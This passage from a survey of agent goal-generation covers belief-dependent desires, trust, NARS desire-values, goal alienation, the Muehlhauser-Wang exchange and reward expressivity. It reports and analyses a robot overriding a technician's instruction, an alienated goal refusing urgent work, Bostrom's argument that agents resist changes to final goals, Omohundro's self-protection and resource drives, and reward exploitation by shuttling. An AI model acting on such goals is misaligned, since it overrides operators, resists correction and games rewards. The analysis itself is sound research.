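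Even then, the definition checks each desire separately, so it would allow two equally strong desires that are each possible but cannot both come true. The planner in the 2008 paper would detect that conflict. Putting possibility before strength also makes the robot overly cautious. If the visitor alone had said that the laboratory was closed, delivery would have been slightly less than fully possible, and the robot would have gone to recharge however strong its desire to deliver.

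The 2014 framework also extends desires to new statements in an odd way. The agent desires φ to the degree that *every* world in which φ is true is satisfactory, and a world is satisfactory if it contains something the agent wants. This works well for the researcher, who wants a ticket and a room but has no use for a ticket alone. But if the robot wants the sample delivered with strength 0.7, it also wants "the sample is delivered and the corridor is flooded" with strength 0.7 or more, because the framework has no way to represent what would make an outcome bad.

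### Controlling an agent through its information

If an agent's goals depend on its beliefs, anyone who controls its information has some control over its goals. A single false report from the ward clerk would have been enough to switch the robot's goal from delivering to recharging, even though the clerk had no access to its rules and didn't tell it to switch. The rules limit this control, because no message can make the robot want something that none of its rules supports. But someone who knew the rules could choose which of the available goals the robot pursued.

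Degrees of trust are a partial defence, since the agent can give less weight to messages from strangers. But if trust is a single number, the agent treats a stranger like a known liar. *Distrust is not Always the Complement of Trust* (da Costa Pereira) gives each source two numbers, a degree of trust *t* and a degree of distrust *d*, which add up to at most 1. The remainder, 1 − *t* − *d*, is the agent's uncertainty about the source.

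In the example, a man called John wants a larger house and is wondering whether to wait for prices to fall. A friend who works in the property business says that they will fall, and John gives him (1, 0), the first number for trust and the second for distrust. John reads the same prediction in a newspaper, which he gives (½, ¼). An estate agent tells him to hurry because prices are soaring, but she has a house to sell, so he gives her (0, 1). A stranger on the bus has heard from a cousin that prices are going up, and gets (0, 0). If John scored only trust, the estate agent and the stranger would both get 0.

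This short position paper does not specify how each pair should change John's beliefs. *Goal Generation from Possibilistic Beliefs Based on Trust and Distrust* (da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi, 2009) uses the two measures to generate goals. Treating a message from a distrusted source as evidence for the opposite would be risky, because a liar who knew that the robot distrusted him could mislead it by telling the truth.

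A different defence is to keep the messages themselves, so that the agent can reconsider them. da Costa Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, in *Changing One's Mind*, criticise the usual practice of giving priority to the newest information, since the order in which messages arrive has nothing to do with how reliable they are. In their framework each message is an argument, with a conclusion and supporting premises, and the agent never forgets one. An argument *A* can attack another by contradicting its conclusion or one of its premises. Its acceptability α(*A*) depends on the trust *T*(*A*) in its source and on the arguments that attack it:

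$$\alpha(A) = \min\Big\{\,T(A),\ 1 - \max_{B\ \text{attacks}\ A} \alpha(B)\Big\}$$

Suppose a timetable that the robot trusts to degree 0.7 lists the laboratory as open, but the clerk says it is closed because there is a notice on the door. The two arguments attack each other. The formula has many solutions in this case, but the procedure for computing it gives only one. It starts from the trust values and adjusts them step by step until they settle at 0.45 for "open" and 0.55 for "closed", regardless of which argument arrived first.

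Next, the laboratory's supervisor, whom the robot trusts to degree 0.9, says the notice is old. This attacks the clerk's premise, so the clerk's argument falls to 0.1 and the timetable's argument returns to 0.7. Under the 2008 operator, the robot could not restore the 0.7, because after the clerk's message it had stored only the number 0.14, with no record of where it came from.

The step from arguments to beliefs does not work as published, however. Da Costa Pereira and colleagues calculate the possibility of a world from the most acceptable argument whose conclusion is true in it and the most acceptable one whose conclusion is false in it:

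$$\pi(\omega) = \min\Big\{1,\ 1 + \max_{A\ \text{true in}\ \omega} \alpha(A) - \max_{B\ \text{false in}\ \omega} \alpha(B)\Big\}$$

A robot might fully accept two unrelated arguments, one that a sample is waiting and one that the laboratory is open. For a world where a sample is waiting but the laboratory is closed, the formula gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which makes that world fully possible. The robot therefore believes only to degree 0 that the laboratory is open and, by the same reasoning, only to degree 0 that a sample is waiting. According to the paper, an agent should fully believe the conclusions in a case like this. Leaving out the first maximum, so that only arguments against a world count, would fix the problem. It also gives the figure reported for the paper's main example, in which a judge believes to degree 0.8 that a murder suspect is innocent. But strongly conflicting arguments could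 then leave no world fully possible.

Da Costa Pereira and colleagues left desires and goals to future work. If the robot's first rule used the restored value of 0.7, the desire to deliver would also return to 0.7. The operator could see why the desire had changed, because the clerk's argument and the supervisor's reply would both be on record. But neither distrust nor arguments would help against someone who had taken over the supervisor's account, because the robot would trust the false message to degree 0.9 and receive no better argument against it.

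### When goals influence beliefs

In the 2008 framework, desires can depend on knowledge, but not the other way around. This simple rule protects against wishful thinking, but it may be too strict when the evidence supports competing beliefs equally. In *The role of goals in belief selection*, Boella, da Costa Pereira and colleagues (2009) argue that an agent may then use its goals to decide what to believe.

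They imagine a politician who wants to be re-elected. He believes that a liberal policy and public spending would each reduce unemployment, and that lower unemployment will get him re-elected. A trusted adviser then convinces him that a liberal policy will *not* get him re-elected. He has to give up either the belief that a liberal policy reduces unemployment or the belief that lower unemployment will get him re-elected, and he has no evidence favoring either.

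If a politician seeking re-election stops believing that lower unemployment wins elections, he will see no way to win and will do nothing. If he keeps that belief, he will raise public spending. This works if the belief is true, and if it is false he would have lost anyway. Keeping the belief therefore cannot hurt his chances of re-election and may improve them. It would be wishful thinking to keep his faith in the liberal policy because he would like it to be true.

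The case is less clear if acting on a false belief has a cost. Suppose the politician also wants to avoid extra spending, though he wants re-election more. If he is cautious and compares the worst outcomes, he would now choose the belief that leads him to do nothing, but if he compares the best outcomes, he would still choose the belief that gives him a chance of winning. Boella and colleagues call comparing the best outcomes wishful thinking, although in the simpler version it leads to the same belief as their own argument.

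They also point out that this reasoning fails if the choice of belief affects the facts. The robot may have no idea whether a porter will come to help. If it chooses to believe that one will, it may not call one, and then nobody comes.

Boella and colleagues have the agent settle on one set of beliefs because this is quicker than reasoning with several. But the politician could raise spending without believing it will work, just as someone can try a door without believing it is unlocked. Adopting the belief can cause problems when other parts of the system use it too. If the robot decides to believe that a door on the long route is unlocked because the route is only worth trying if it is, the robot may also tell a porter that the door is unlocked. It would be safer to store this as an assumption of that one plan.

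A broader argument is that any agent should keep its predictions separate from its goal-seeking. It should predict what is likely to happen, including outcomes it would hate, and use its goals only to choose what to do next. An agent that avoids thinking about bad outcomes, or marks them as improbable to ignore them, will be unprepared when they happen, and so will be worse at achieving its goals as well as at predicting. The argument rests on informal observation of how people behave, not on experiments on people or machines. Thomason's logic includes a similar separation, because it gives beliefs priority over desires.

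It is difficult to keep an agent's beliefs completely separate from its goals when the agent also has to judge its sources. In a framework by Pereira, Tettamanzi and Villata, whether an agent accepts a message depends partly on its own goals and on what it believes the source's goals to be. This can be good reasoning. John has grounds to doubt the estate agent because she gains if he buys now, while he wants to pay as little as possible. He would be thinking wishfully if he doubted her only because he hoped for lower prices. One test is whether he would be just as suspicious of an equally self-interested seller who told him what he wanted to hear.

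## Goals as conclusions with evidence attached: the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System

A degree of belief between 0 and 1 does not show how much evidence supports it. A robot that has ridden the lift twice and one that has ridden it two hundred times might both believe to degree 0.9 that it works, but a breakdown should change the first robot's belief much more. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, designed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) to keep track of this difference. NARS stores two numbers with every belief and calculates how desirable something is with the same arithmetic it uses for beliefs.

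Wang assumes that an intelligent system never has enough knowledge or computing time for everything it has to do. The system can therefore revise any of its beliefs when it gets new evidence, which is why he calls it non-axiomatic. Its goals will also conflict and change. In his course notes *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, Wang objects that other AI designs treat goals as certain, static and complete.

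### Counting the evidence

Wang (2010), in *Non-Axiomatic Logic (NAL) Specification*, gives each statement a *truth-value* made up of a frequency *f* and a confidence *c*:

$$f = \frac{w^+}{w} \qquad\qquad c = \frac{w}{w+k}$$

Here *w*⁺ is the amount of evidence for the statement, *w* is the total amount of evidence for and against it, and *k* is a positive constant, usually 1. Frequency is the share of the evidence that is favourable. Confidence is the share of the total evidence that the current evidence would make up after *k* more pieces arrived. It approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it.

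If the robot has taken the lift twice and delivered the sample both times, its belief that taking the lift leads to delivery has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 2/3. After 20 successes in 20 trips, the frequency is still 1 but the confidence is 0.95. After 10 successes in 20 trips, the confidence is still 0.95 but the frequency is 0.5, so the robot has fairly strong evidence that the lift is unreliable. A robot that has never taken the lift has a confidence of 0. The designer's choice of *k* determines how quickly confidence grows. With *k* = 10, two successful trips would give a confidence of only 0.17.

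When two sources give separate evidence about the same statement, NARS adds the evidence together. Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence* describes the result as a compromise between the conflicting beliefs. Suppose the robot's belief that the lift is working has truth-value (1; 0.9), which corresponds to nine units of evidence. The visitor's remark that the lift looks broken has a confidence of 0.5, or one unit, and moves the belief to (0.9; 0.91). A fault report from the lift's controller, with a confidence of 0.99, or 99 units, would instead have moved it to (0.08; 0.99). The order of the messages doesn't affect the result, but someone still has to decide how much confidence each source deserves.

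### A desire is a belief about the desired state

To bring goals into the same scheme, Wang introduces a statement *D*, which stands for the state that the system desires and summarises all its current goals. The *desire-value* of an event *E* is the truth-value of the statement

$$E \Rightarrow D$$

which means that *E* leads to the desired state. Wang calls *D* "virtual" because it is not an item in the system's memory. It exists only in the theory, where it lets him define desire in terms of evidence. An operator therefore cannot open a record of *D* and edit it. The memory contains only particular events, such as "sample delivered", and their desire-values.

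This definition turns the search for a means into ordinary deduction. If *A* leads to *C*, and *C* leads to the desired state, then *A* leads to the desired state. With an exclamation mark for a goal, the rule is

$$\{A \Rightarrow C,\ \ C!\} \vdash A!$$

The conclusion's desire-value depends on the evidence for both premises. If these have the values (*f*₁; *c*₁) and (*f*₂; *c*₂), the deduction formula, as Hammer gives it in *Reasoning-Learning Systems Based on Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System Theory* (2022), is

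$$(f_1 f_2;\ f_1 f_2 c_1 c_2)$$

Suppose a nurse gives the robot the goal "sample delivered" with value (1; 0.9). The robot combines this goal with its belief about how often taking the lift leads to delivery, and derives a desire to take the lift. To compare desires, NARS reduces each one's value (*f*; *c*) to a single number, the *expectation* *e* = *c*(*f* − 0.5) + 0.5. An expectation of 0.5 is neutral.

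| Successful lift trips | Belief that the lift leads to delivery | Desire to take the lift | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | (1; 0.67) | (1; 0.6) | 0.80 |
| 20 of 20 | (1; 0.95) | (1; 0.86) | 0.93 |
| 15 of 20 | (0.75; 0.95) | (0.75; 0.64) | 0.66 |
| 0 of 20 | (0; 0.95) | (0; 0) | 0.50 |

The robot's desire for the delivery is the same in every row, and only its experience of the lift differs. Desires also weaken along a chain of means, because each inference multiplies the confidences together. If the robot derives a desire to call the lift from its desire to take it, the new desire can be at most as strong as the old one.

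In the last row, twenty failures give the robot good evidence that the lift is useless, yet its desire to take the lift has a confidence of 0, the same as if it knew nothing about lifts. Under this formula, evidence that a means fails can reduce the support for using it but can't count as a reason against using it.

The goal "sample delivered" has its value because the nurse entered it. Wang calls goals entered this way *original* and those the system works out *derivative*. Evidence about lifts affects only the derivative goal of taking a lift. Whether evidence could also establish what leads to *D* is a separate question.

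### From a desire to a goal the robot pursues

When NARS derives a goal, it first adjusts the desire-value of the event concerned, then decides whether to pursue that event. An event whose desire-value is too low remains a desire. In *A General Theory of Intelligence*, Wang explains that if the system acted on a derived goal immediately, it might carry out an operation for that goal and then discover that it had ruined a more important one.

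The system merges desire-values the same way it merges beliefs, by adding up the evidence. Separate reasons can therefore combine, unlike in da Costa Pereira and Tettamanzi's framework, where ten weak reasons count for no more than one. If two different goals each give the robot a desire of (1; 0.6) to take the lift, the merged value is (1; 0.75).

Merging can also let evidence that an action works outweigh an instruction not to take it. Suppose a technician tells the robot not to use the lift, and this enters as a desire-value of (0; 0.75), or three units of evidence against taking it. A robot with two successful trips has 1.5 units in favour, so its expectation falls to 0.36. A robot with 20 successful trips has six units in favour, so its expectation falls only to 0.65. If both robots act on anything above 0.6, the experienced one will take the lift despite the instruction. It has more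 evidence that the lift works, though its desire for the delivery is no stronger, and the merged number does not separate evidence from desire. The designer could prevent this by entering the technician's instructions with a much higher confidence.

In Wang's 2010 rule, the decision to pursue a goal also depends on whether the system believes that there is some way to achieve it. If *d* is the expected desirability of the goal and *p* is its expected plausibility, the system pursues it when

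$$p\,(d - 0.5) + 0.5 > t$$

where *t* is a threshold above 0.5. (Wang's definition swaps the two letters, but he adds that plausibility plays the part of confidence in this formula.)

The rule works as a graded realism constraint. The robot's desire for delivery has an expectation of 0.95. If the robot has no idea whether it can deliver the sample, *p* is 0.5 and the result is about 0.73. If it has strong evidence that it cannot, with a truth-value of (0; 0.9), *p* is 0.05 and the result is 0.52. With a threshold of 0.6, the robot would try to deliver to a laboratory that might be locked, but not to one it had good reason to think was closed. Weak realism leads to the same two decisions, but with this rule the designer can make the robot bolder or more cautious by lowering or raising the threshold.

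### Pressing a button in order not to be hurt

The system also needs a way to represent things it should avoid. Programmers have usually written "avoid being hurt" as a goal with a negation inside it, "not hurt!". Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, shows that this can lead a system to do the very thing that hurts it. His example has a button, a light and three premises:

- pressing the button while the light is on leads to being hurt (0.7; 0.99);
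- pressing the button leads to not being hurt (0.9; 0.99);
- the system has the goal of not being hurt (1; 0.99).

The system should never press the button while the light is on, and it has no reason to press it at other times. But if pressing usually leads to not being hurt, and not being hurt is a goal, the system derives pressing as a goal by backward inference. The deduction formula gives this goal a desire-value of (0.9; 0.88), so the system presses the button to stay safe.

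When the light comes on, the system also has a reason not to press. But that reason rests on a frequency of 0.7, while the reason to press rests on one of 0.9. Their expectations are about 0.64 and 0.85, so the system may press anyway. The hospital robot could make the same mistake if a programmer gave it the goal of not dropping samples. Almost every trip along the corridor ends without a dropped sample, so the robot would have a reason to keep driving up and down.

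Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity in "not hurt!". It can mean that the absence of hurt leads to the desired state, or that being hurt leads away from it:

$$(\neg\textit{hurt}) \Rightarrow D \qquad\qquad \textit{hurt} \Rightarrow \neg D$$

On the left-hand reading, anything usually followed by an absence of hurt counts as a means. Xu uses the right-hand reading to define an *anti-goal*, an event that the system avoids. Under a separate rule, if *A* leads to *C* and *C* is an anti-goal, *A* also becomes an anti-goal. In the example, the system now has a reason not to press while the light is on. If one converts it with Xu's rules, the general belief that pressing is harmless still supports pressing, but the expectation drops from 0.85 to 0.54, barely above neutral. Anti-goals also provide reasons against a means, which the deduction formula could not produce from ordinary goals.

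Sometimes a system has to act to avoid something, for example by turning on a fan to keep a machine from overheating. Xu adds an operation called *prevent* for such cases. To use it, the system must have evidence both that the machine stays cool with the fan on and that it overheats with the fan off. The system can then conclude that the fan prevents overheating, turn the anti-goal of overheating into a goal of preventing it, and derive the goal of turning on the fan.

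Xu tested the new rules in four small simulations in which pressing the button under the light produced food, produced hurt, prevented hurt or prevented food. Each ran for 160 cycles. During the first 80, the system sometimes pressed the button and sometimes did not, so that it could learn what happened. After that, it acted on its own conclusions. It behaved as intended in all four simulations, pressing the button to get food or prevent hurt and otherwise leaving it alone. However, the beliefs it learned all had a frequency of 1, so the simulations did not include the conflict between 0.7 and 0.9 that creates the paradox.

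The rule for ordinary goals also doesn't compare acting with not acting. If food arrived nine times out of ten whether or not the system pressed the button, the system would still derive a goal of pressing it, because food would usually follow. Xu regards this kind of inference as appropriate when the outcome is one of the system's goals, but pressing the button here would be as pointless as pressing it to avoid a hurt that was not going to happen. A system would need to make the comparison for its goals as well as its anti-goals.

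### When a means becomes an end

NARS processes a derived goal independently of the goal it came from. In *Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (2021), Hahm, Xu and Wang describe derived goals as both means to their parent goals and independent motivations. The idea comes from the psychologist Gordon Allport, who described it in people in 1937 and called it "functional autonomy". Wang uses the term *goal alienation* when the link between a derived goal and its parent has become only historical.

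An alienated goal can outlast its parent goal. Suppose the robot has learned that a charged battery leads to deliveries, and each new delivery goal has added to its desire to stay charged. If the hospital stops sending samples by robot, the robot may keep charging itself even though it has no deliveries to make. An alienated goal can also block its parent. While the hospital is still using the robot, the desire to stay charged might be strong enough that the robot refuses an urgent delivery because the trip would run the battery down.

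Several of the designs described earlier avoid this by keeping the link between a derived goal and its parent. CANPLAN2 drops a means when the higher goal has ended, and in Wassel and Thomason's proposal a derived desire disappears along with the desire that produced it. Wang has two reasons for not doing the same in NARS. A system with limited resources cannot remember how every goal arose and check this each time. A derived goal may also still be useful after its parent has gone, because other goals may need it or the same parent may come back. NARS does keep a limited record of where a goal came from.

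He also argues that alienation is unavoidable and that "to ban it means to ban intelligence all together." Designers could let the system derive only goals that it can prove consistent with the original ones, but Wang thinks the result would be a conventional program that does only what its users literally ask. He adds that much of what people value comes from alienation. Music and games probably began as means to other ends, and many high achievers enjoy their work for its own sake.

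Wang's argument covers two problems and is stronger for the first. A robot with limited knowledge may wrongly believe that *B* is a step towards *A* when achieving *B* would make *A* impossible, and keeping records would not prevent that mistake. The robot that charges itself for no purpose has lost track of a reason, and it could record the reasons for its most influential goals without doing so for every goal. Hahm and colleagues mention another partial remedy, which is to re-enter the original goals from time to time so that they do not fade.

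Alienation makes derived goals even harder for an operator to remove, because a derived goal may survive after the operator deletes the original. To be sure of removing the derived goal, the operator would have to deal with both goals and the belief that connects them.

### Designing a system's goals or educating the system

Wang concludes that the people responsible for an intelligent system have to control its experience as well as its original goals, because every derived goal comes from a parent goal and a belief. He defended this view in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange with Luke Muehlhauser. Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that studied the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI).

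In the exchange, Wang argues that a friendly AI would be mainly the result of education. Two systems with the same design and the same original goals can end up with very different derived goals if they have different experiences. He compares designing a safe AI to requiring parents to have only children who will never become criminals. Education would not guarantee safety either, because nobody can control everything a system experiences, and even a well-educated system could do damage out of ignorance in a new situation.

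Muehlhauser accepts that a system's *instrumental* goals, the ones it pursues as means, will change with experience. But he expects an advanced system to protect its *final* goals, which it pursues for their own sake. Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, he argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason to prevent anyone from changing them. For the same reason, a sufficiently capable agent would guard against drift in its own goals and try to keep instrumental goals from becoming final ones.

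Bostrom's argument assumes that an agent treats its final goals differently from its other goals, so it fits some designs better than others. NARS distinguishes original goals from derived ones by where they came from, but once in memory they all compete on the same terms. NARS could still derive a goal of preserving "sample delivered" if it believed that keeping this goal would lead to more deliveries. But that would be one more derived goal, which could lose out to others or become alienated in turn, so NARS might not keep the original goal.

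Muehlhauser also argues that the more knowledge and resources a system has, the more confidently one can predict that it will achieve its final goals, even if one cannot predict how. The difficulty is specifying those goals correctly, and he thinks researchers can work on this before anyone builds an AGI, for example by studying how to find out what people want. Wang replies that people will learn how to educate such systems mostly by interacting with "baby AGIs", and that nobody has good enough evidence to ask other researchers to slow down. One reader of the exchange commented that if building an AGI is like raising a child, but with a much less certain outcome, this is a reason not to build one, because people are not very good at raising children.

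*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (Wang, 2012) discusses a related argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro that an AGI will usually derive goals such as protecting itself and acquiring resources, whatever its original goals. Wang agrees that this is very likely, but argues that a system with a goal of acquiring resources need not pursue it at all costs, because it also has other goals. People have dangerous goals too, and Wang thinks the solution in both cases is to keep such goals from becoming dominant, since one cannot stop them from forming.

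Merging desire-values does not by itself achieve this. Resources are useful for almost everything, so almost every goal the system has would add evidence for acquiring them. This desire would tend to grow stronger as the system gained goals, and other goals could restrain it only if they supplied enough evidence against it.

### A comparison with learning from rewards

NARS can learn the beliefs it uses to derive its goals, so a programmer does not have to write them. Brady (2026), in *DriftScript*, gives a small example in a new programming language for such agents. The agent twice sees food, grabs, and then has food. When it later sees food and receives the goal of having food, it grabs, because it has learned from the earlier experiences that grabbing leads to having food. In another of Brady's examples, the programmer supplies the beliefs, and an agent with the goal of getting inside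 infers that it must pick up a key before it can unlock the door. Brady warns that longer chains may not succeed, partly because the agent can take only a limited number of reasoning steps.

Hammer tested this kind of learning in OpenNARS for Applications (ONA), his own version of NARS. ONA keeps a list of the 20 most recent events. When a result follows a situation and an action, ONA adds evidence that the two lead to that result. Each time the situation and action recur, ONA first adds a little evidence against this belief. If the result follows again, the new positive evidence outweighs the negative evidence. ONA often tries actions at random early on, and does so less as it becomes more confident about how to reach its goal.

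Hammer compared ONA with *Q-learning*, a method from 1989 in which an agent learns from numerical rewards. The agent keeps a table of estimates of how much reward will follow each action in each state. He gave both programs the same information. In Space Invaders, for example, their only input was whether the enemy was to the left, to the right or straight ahead. When the wanted event occurred, ONA received it as the achievement of its goal and the Q-learner received a reward of 1. Each program ran ten times on each task, for 10,000 steps per run. Their average final scores were as follows.

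| Task | Measure | ONA | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | Share of shots that hit | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Pong, with a "stop" action | Share of balls hit | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Pong, without it | Share of balls hit | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Robot in a grid with walls | Pieces of food collected | 91 | 87 |

The only large difference is in the version of Pong with a "stop" action, which ONA learned to use in seven of its ten runs and the Q-learner never learned to use. In this version, the bat keeps moving after a "left" or "right" command until the program stops it, so what happens next depends on earlier commands as well as the latest one. Hammer attributes the difference to this, because Q-learning assumes that the current state and action are enough to predict the next state. When he removed the "stop" action, the two programs scored almost the same, which supports his explanation.

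The Q-learner's settings may also have contributed. Hammer set its discount factor to 0.1, so a reward one step later counted for a tenth as much, and he reports no other value. This makes it hard to learn an action that is rewarded only several steps later, although the Q-learner did well with the same setting in the simpler version of Pong. The result for the grid robot is less clear than it looks in the table, because Hammer describes Q-learning as slightly ahead at the end of the same runs. The tests show that an agent that derives its goals from evidence can match a simple reward learner on small tasks. They did not include reward learners that use neural networks, as most now do.

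Xu also points out that a reward learner normally takes the best available action, even if all the actions have poor predicted outcomes, while NARS does nothing unless some action has enough support. To make the comparison with NARS fair, Hammer had to give the Q-learner an extra action called "nothing".

Hammer also kept the goal fixed throughout each task, because the Q-learner's table estimates reward for one particular goal, and the Q-learner would have to learn new estimates if that goal changed. ONA's belief that turning left leads to the food being straight ahead does not depend on whether reaching the food is a goal, so ONA could use the same belief for a new goal or to keep away from food. This ought to be the main advantage of deriving goals from beliefs, but Hammer left the experiment with changing goals for later work.

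## Goals as rewards and as prior probabilities

The Q-learner in Hammer's tests learned from rewards and never received a goal such as "reach the food". The designer of such an agent expresses the goal as a reward function, which might give the hospital robot +10 for each delivered sample and −1 for each minute of travel. Other designers express the goal as a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent then chooses actions by inference.

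### What a reward of 7 means

Reinforcement learning usually describes an agent's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, which leads to a new state with a certain probability and produces a reward. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state. Its value is the expected total reward from the starting state, with rewards usually counting for less the later they arrive:

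$$V^{\pi}(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward function is *Markov* if each reward depends only on the agent's latest experience. Richard Sutton, a founder of the field, proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a numerical reward.

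Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, apply the linguistic distinction between form and meaning to goals. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" have different forms but the same meaning. In Abel and Ho's view, a reward function is only the form of a goal, and its meaning is the set of preferences between policies that it produces. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. If a designer doubles every reward, the agent still ranks every policy in the same order.

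A designer may also add rewards only to help the agent learn. A robot that gets a reward only on delivery might wander for a long time before it finds the laboratory, so the designer could add +1 for every metre it moves closer. But the robot could then earn more by driving back and forth than by delivering anything. If it also loses 1 for every metre it moves away, driving back and forth earns nothing. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that extra rewards of this kind, which equal the new state's score minus the old state's score, do not change which policies are best. An engineer who reads a reward function therefore cannot assume that everything it rewards is part of the goal.

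### Goals that no reward can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who uses rewards to convey a task to a learning agent, Bob. In the simplest case, Alice divides the possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses her task if all the acceptable policies have the same value and every other policy has a lower one. Abel and colleagues prove that for some environments and some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function expresses the task.

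One of their examples needs only two states and two actions. Suppose the robot shuttles between a ward and the laboratory, and can take the east or west lift each way. To spread the wear, the hospital wants it to go out in one lift and come back in the other, in either order. Let $x_E$ and $x_W$ be the total discounted reward from always going out by the east or the west lift, and $y_E$ and $y_W$ the totals for coming back.

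| Out | Back | Acceptable? | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | West | Yes | $x_E + y_W$ |
| West | East | Yes | $x_W + y_E$ |
| East | East | No | $x_E + y_E$ |
| West | West | No | $x_W + y_W$ |

The values of the two acceptable policies add up to $x_E + x_W + y_E + y_W$, and so do the values of the two unacceptable ones. The hospital therefore cannot choose rewards that make both unacceptable policies worse than both acceptable ones.

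The difficulty disappears if the robot's state includes the lift it used last, because the reward can then depend on whether it switched lifts. The theorem therefore limits what a reward can express *for a given description of the state*.

*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that a set of policies is the set of optimal policies for some Markov reward function if and only if it can be defined by listing the permitted actions for each state separately. No such reward can therefore make the optimal policies on a grid exactly those that always go in the same direction, because the list would have to permit all four directions in every square, which would also permit zigzagging. Nor can a Markov reward make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

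Writing a reward function is easier for a designer who has one particular policy in mind. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a reward of +1 for doing what the policy prescribes, and −1 for anything else, is enough. But to write this reward function, the designer must already know the right action in every state, so the function is effectively a lookup table of those actions.

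To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some sets had no suitable reward function, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Their algorithm efficiently finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward function expresses it in both, so Alice may need to know which environment Bob will work in.

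One way round the limit is to give a reward made up of several numbers at each step. Miura (2023) proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* that such a reward can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases. The hospital, for instance, could keep a separate tally for each lift and require that neither stay at zero.

### When a reward is enough

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between lotteries over histories. They prove that a Markov reward function, with a discount factor that may vary from one event to another, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five conditions:

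- **Completeness.** For any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it likes *A* at least as much as *B*, and *B* at least as much as *C*, it likes *A* at least as much as *C*.
- **Independence.** Mixing *A* and *B* with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which it prefers.
- **Continuity.** If *B* ranks between *A* and *C*, some mixture of *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*.
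- **Temporal γ-indifference.** Putting the same event in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that event.

The first four are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and they guarantee that some utility function *u* represents the preferences. They also guarantee a reward function, but one that may depend on everything that has happened so far. With the fifth condition, the utility of an event *t* followed by a history *h* becomes

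$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

so the reward for *t* no longer depends on the rest of the history.

The hospital's preference about lifts breaks the fifth condition. The better lift for the return trip, east or west, is the one not used on the outward trip, so changing the outward lift reverses the ranking of the two return trips. The factor γ can shrink the difference between two return trips, but it cannot reverse their order.

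Goals with a strict limit can violate independence. Suppose the hospital wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that the chance of dropping a sample is at most 1%. Driving fast delivers more but carries a 2% risk, so the hospital prefers driving slowly, which carries none. If a coin toss decides between fast and slow, the overall risk is 1%, within the limit, and the robot delivers more on average than if it always drove slowly. The hospital should therefore prefer the coin toss to always driving slowly, so mixing each option half and half with slow driving reverses its preference.

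*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values cannot be compared or traded against each other. Even if the hospital has no view on how many minutes of delay would justify a breach of a patient's privacy, a single reward function will imply a specific number.

Bowling and colleagues also apply the theorem to preferences that belong to a designer rather than to the agent. The designer, who may observe things that the agent cannot, then uses the reward function to pass existing preferences on to the agent.

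### Planning with a reward and training with one

Some agents consult their reward function while they plan. Such an agent uses a model of its environment to search through possible futures and adds up the rewards along each. If an operator changes the reward for delivery, the agent's next plan reflects the change, so the reward function works as a stored goal.

In other agents, as Juechems and Summerfield describe in *Where does value come from?*, reward is used only to update the agent's estimates of how valuable its options are. Once training is over, an engineer could delete the reward function without changing the agent's behavior, because the agent doesn't use it to make decisions. Finding out what training has left inside a neural network then requires experiments.

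Psychologists use a similar test on animals. In an example that Abel and Ho mention, experimenters move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old place, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal, and if it keeps going there, they attribute its behaviour to habit. If the hospital moved its laboratory to another floor, a planning robot would change its route as soon as someone updated its map. A robot that relied only on trained responses might keep going to the old floor until it had learned otherwise from new rewards.

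Engineers write reward functions by hand, but nobody does this for animals. Juechems and Summerfield argue that an animal has to work out for itself how rewarding something is. They suggest that it stores desired internal states, or *setpoints*, for things such as hydration, and that the reward is the amount by which an event brings it closer to them:

$$\text{reward} = d(\theta, \theta^*) - d(\theta', \theta^*)$$

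Here θ is the present state, θ′ the state after the event, θ\* the setpoint and *d* a measure of distance. The same drink is very rewarding to a thirsty animal but worth nothing to a fully hydrated one. A robot with a setpoint of 80% charge would likewise value charging more when its battery was low. The robot would store the setpoint and derive the reward from it.

### Inferring the plan from success

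A planning agent can also assume that its plan has succeeded and infer which actions it must have taken. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how this works. An ordinary model of the environment gives the probability of each next state, $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, and contains nothing about which states are better. To add the goal, the designer introduces a yes-or-no event $O_t$, meaning "step *t* was optimal", and sets its probability to

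$$p(O_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp\big(r(s_t, a_t)\big)$$

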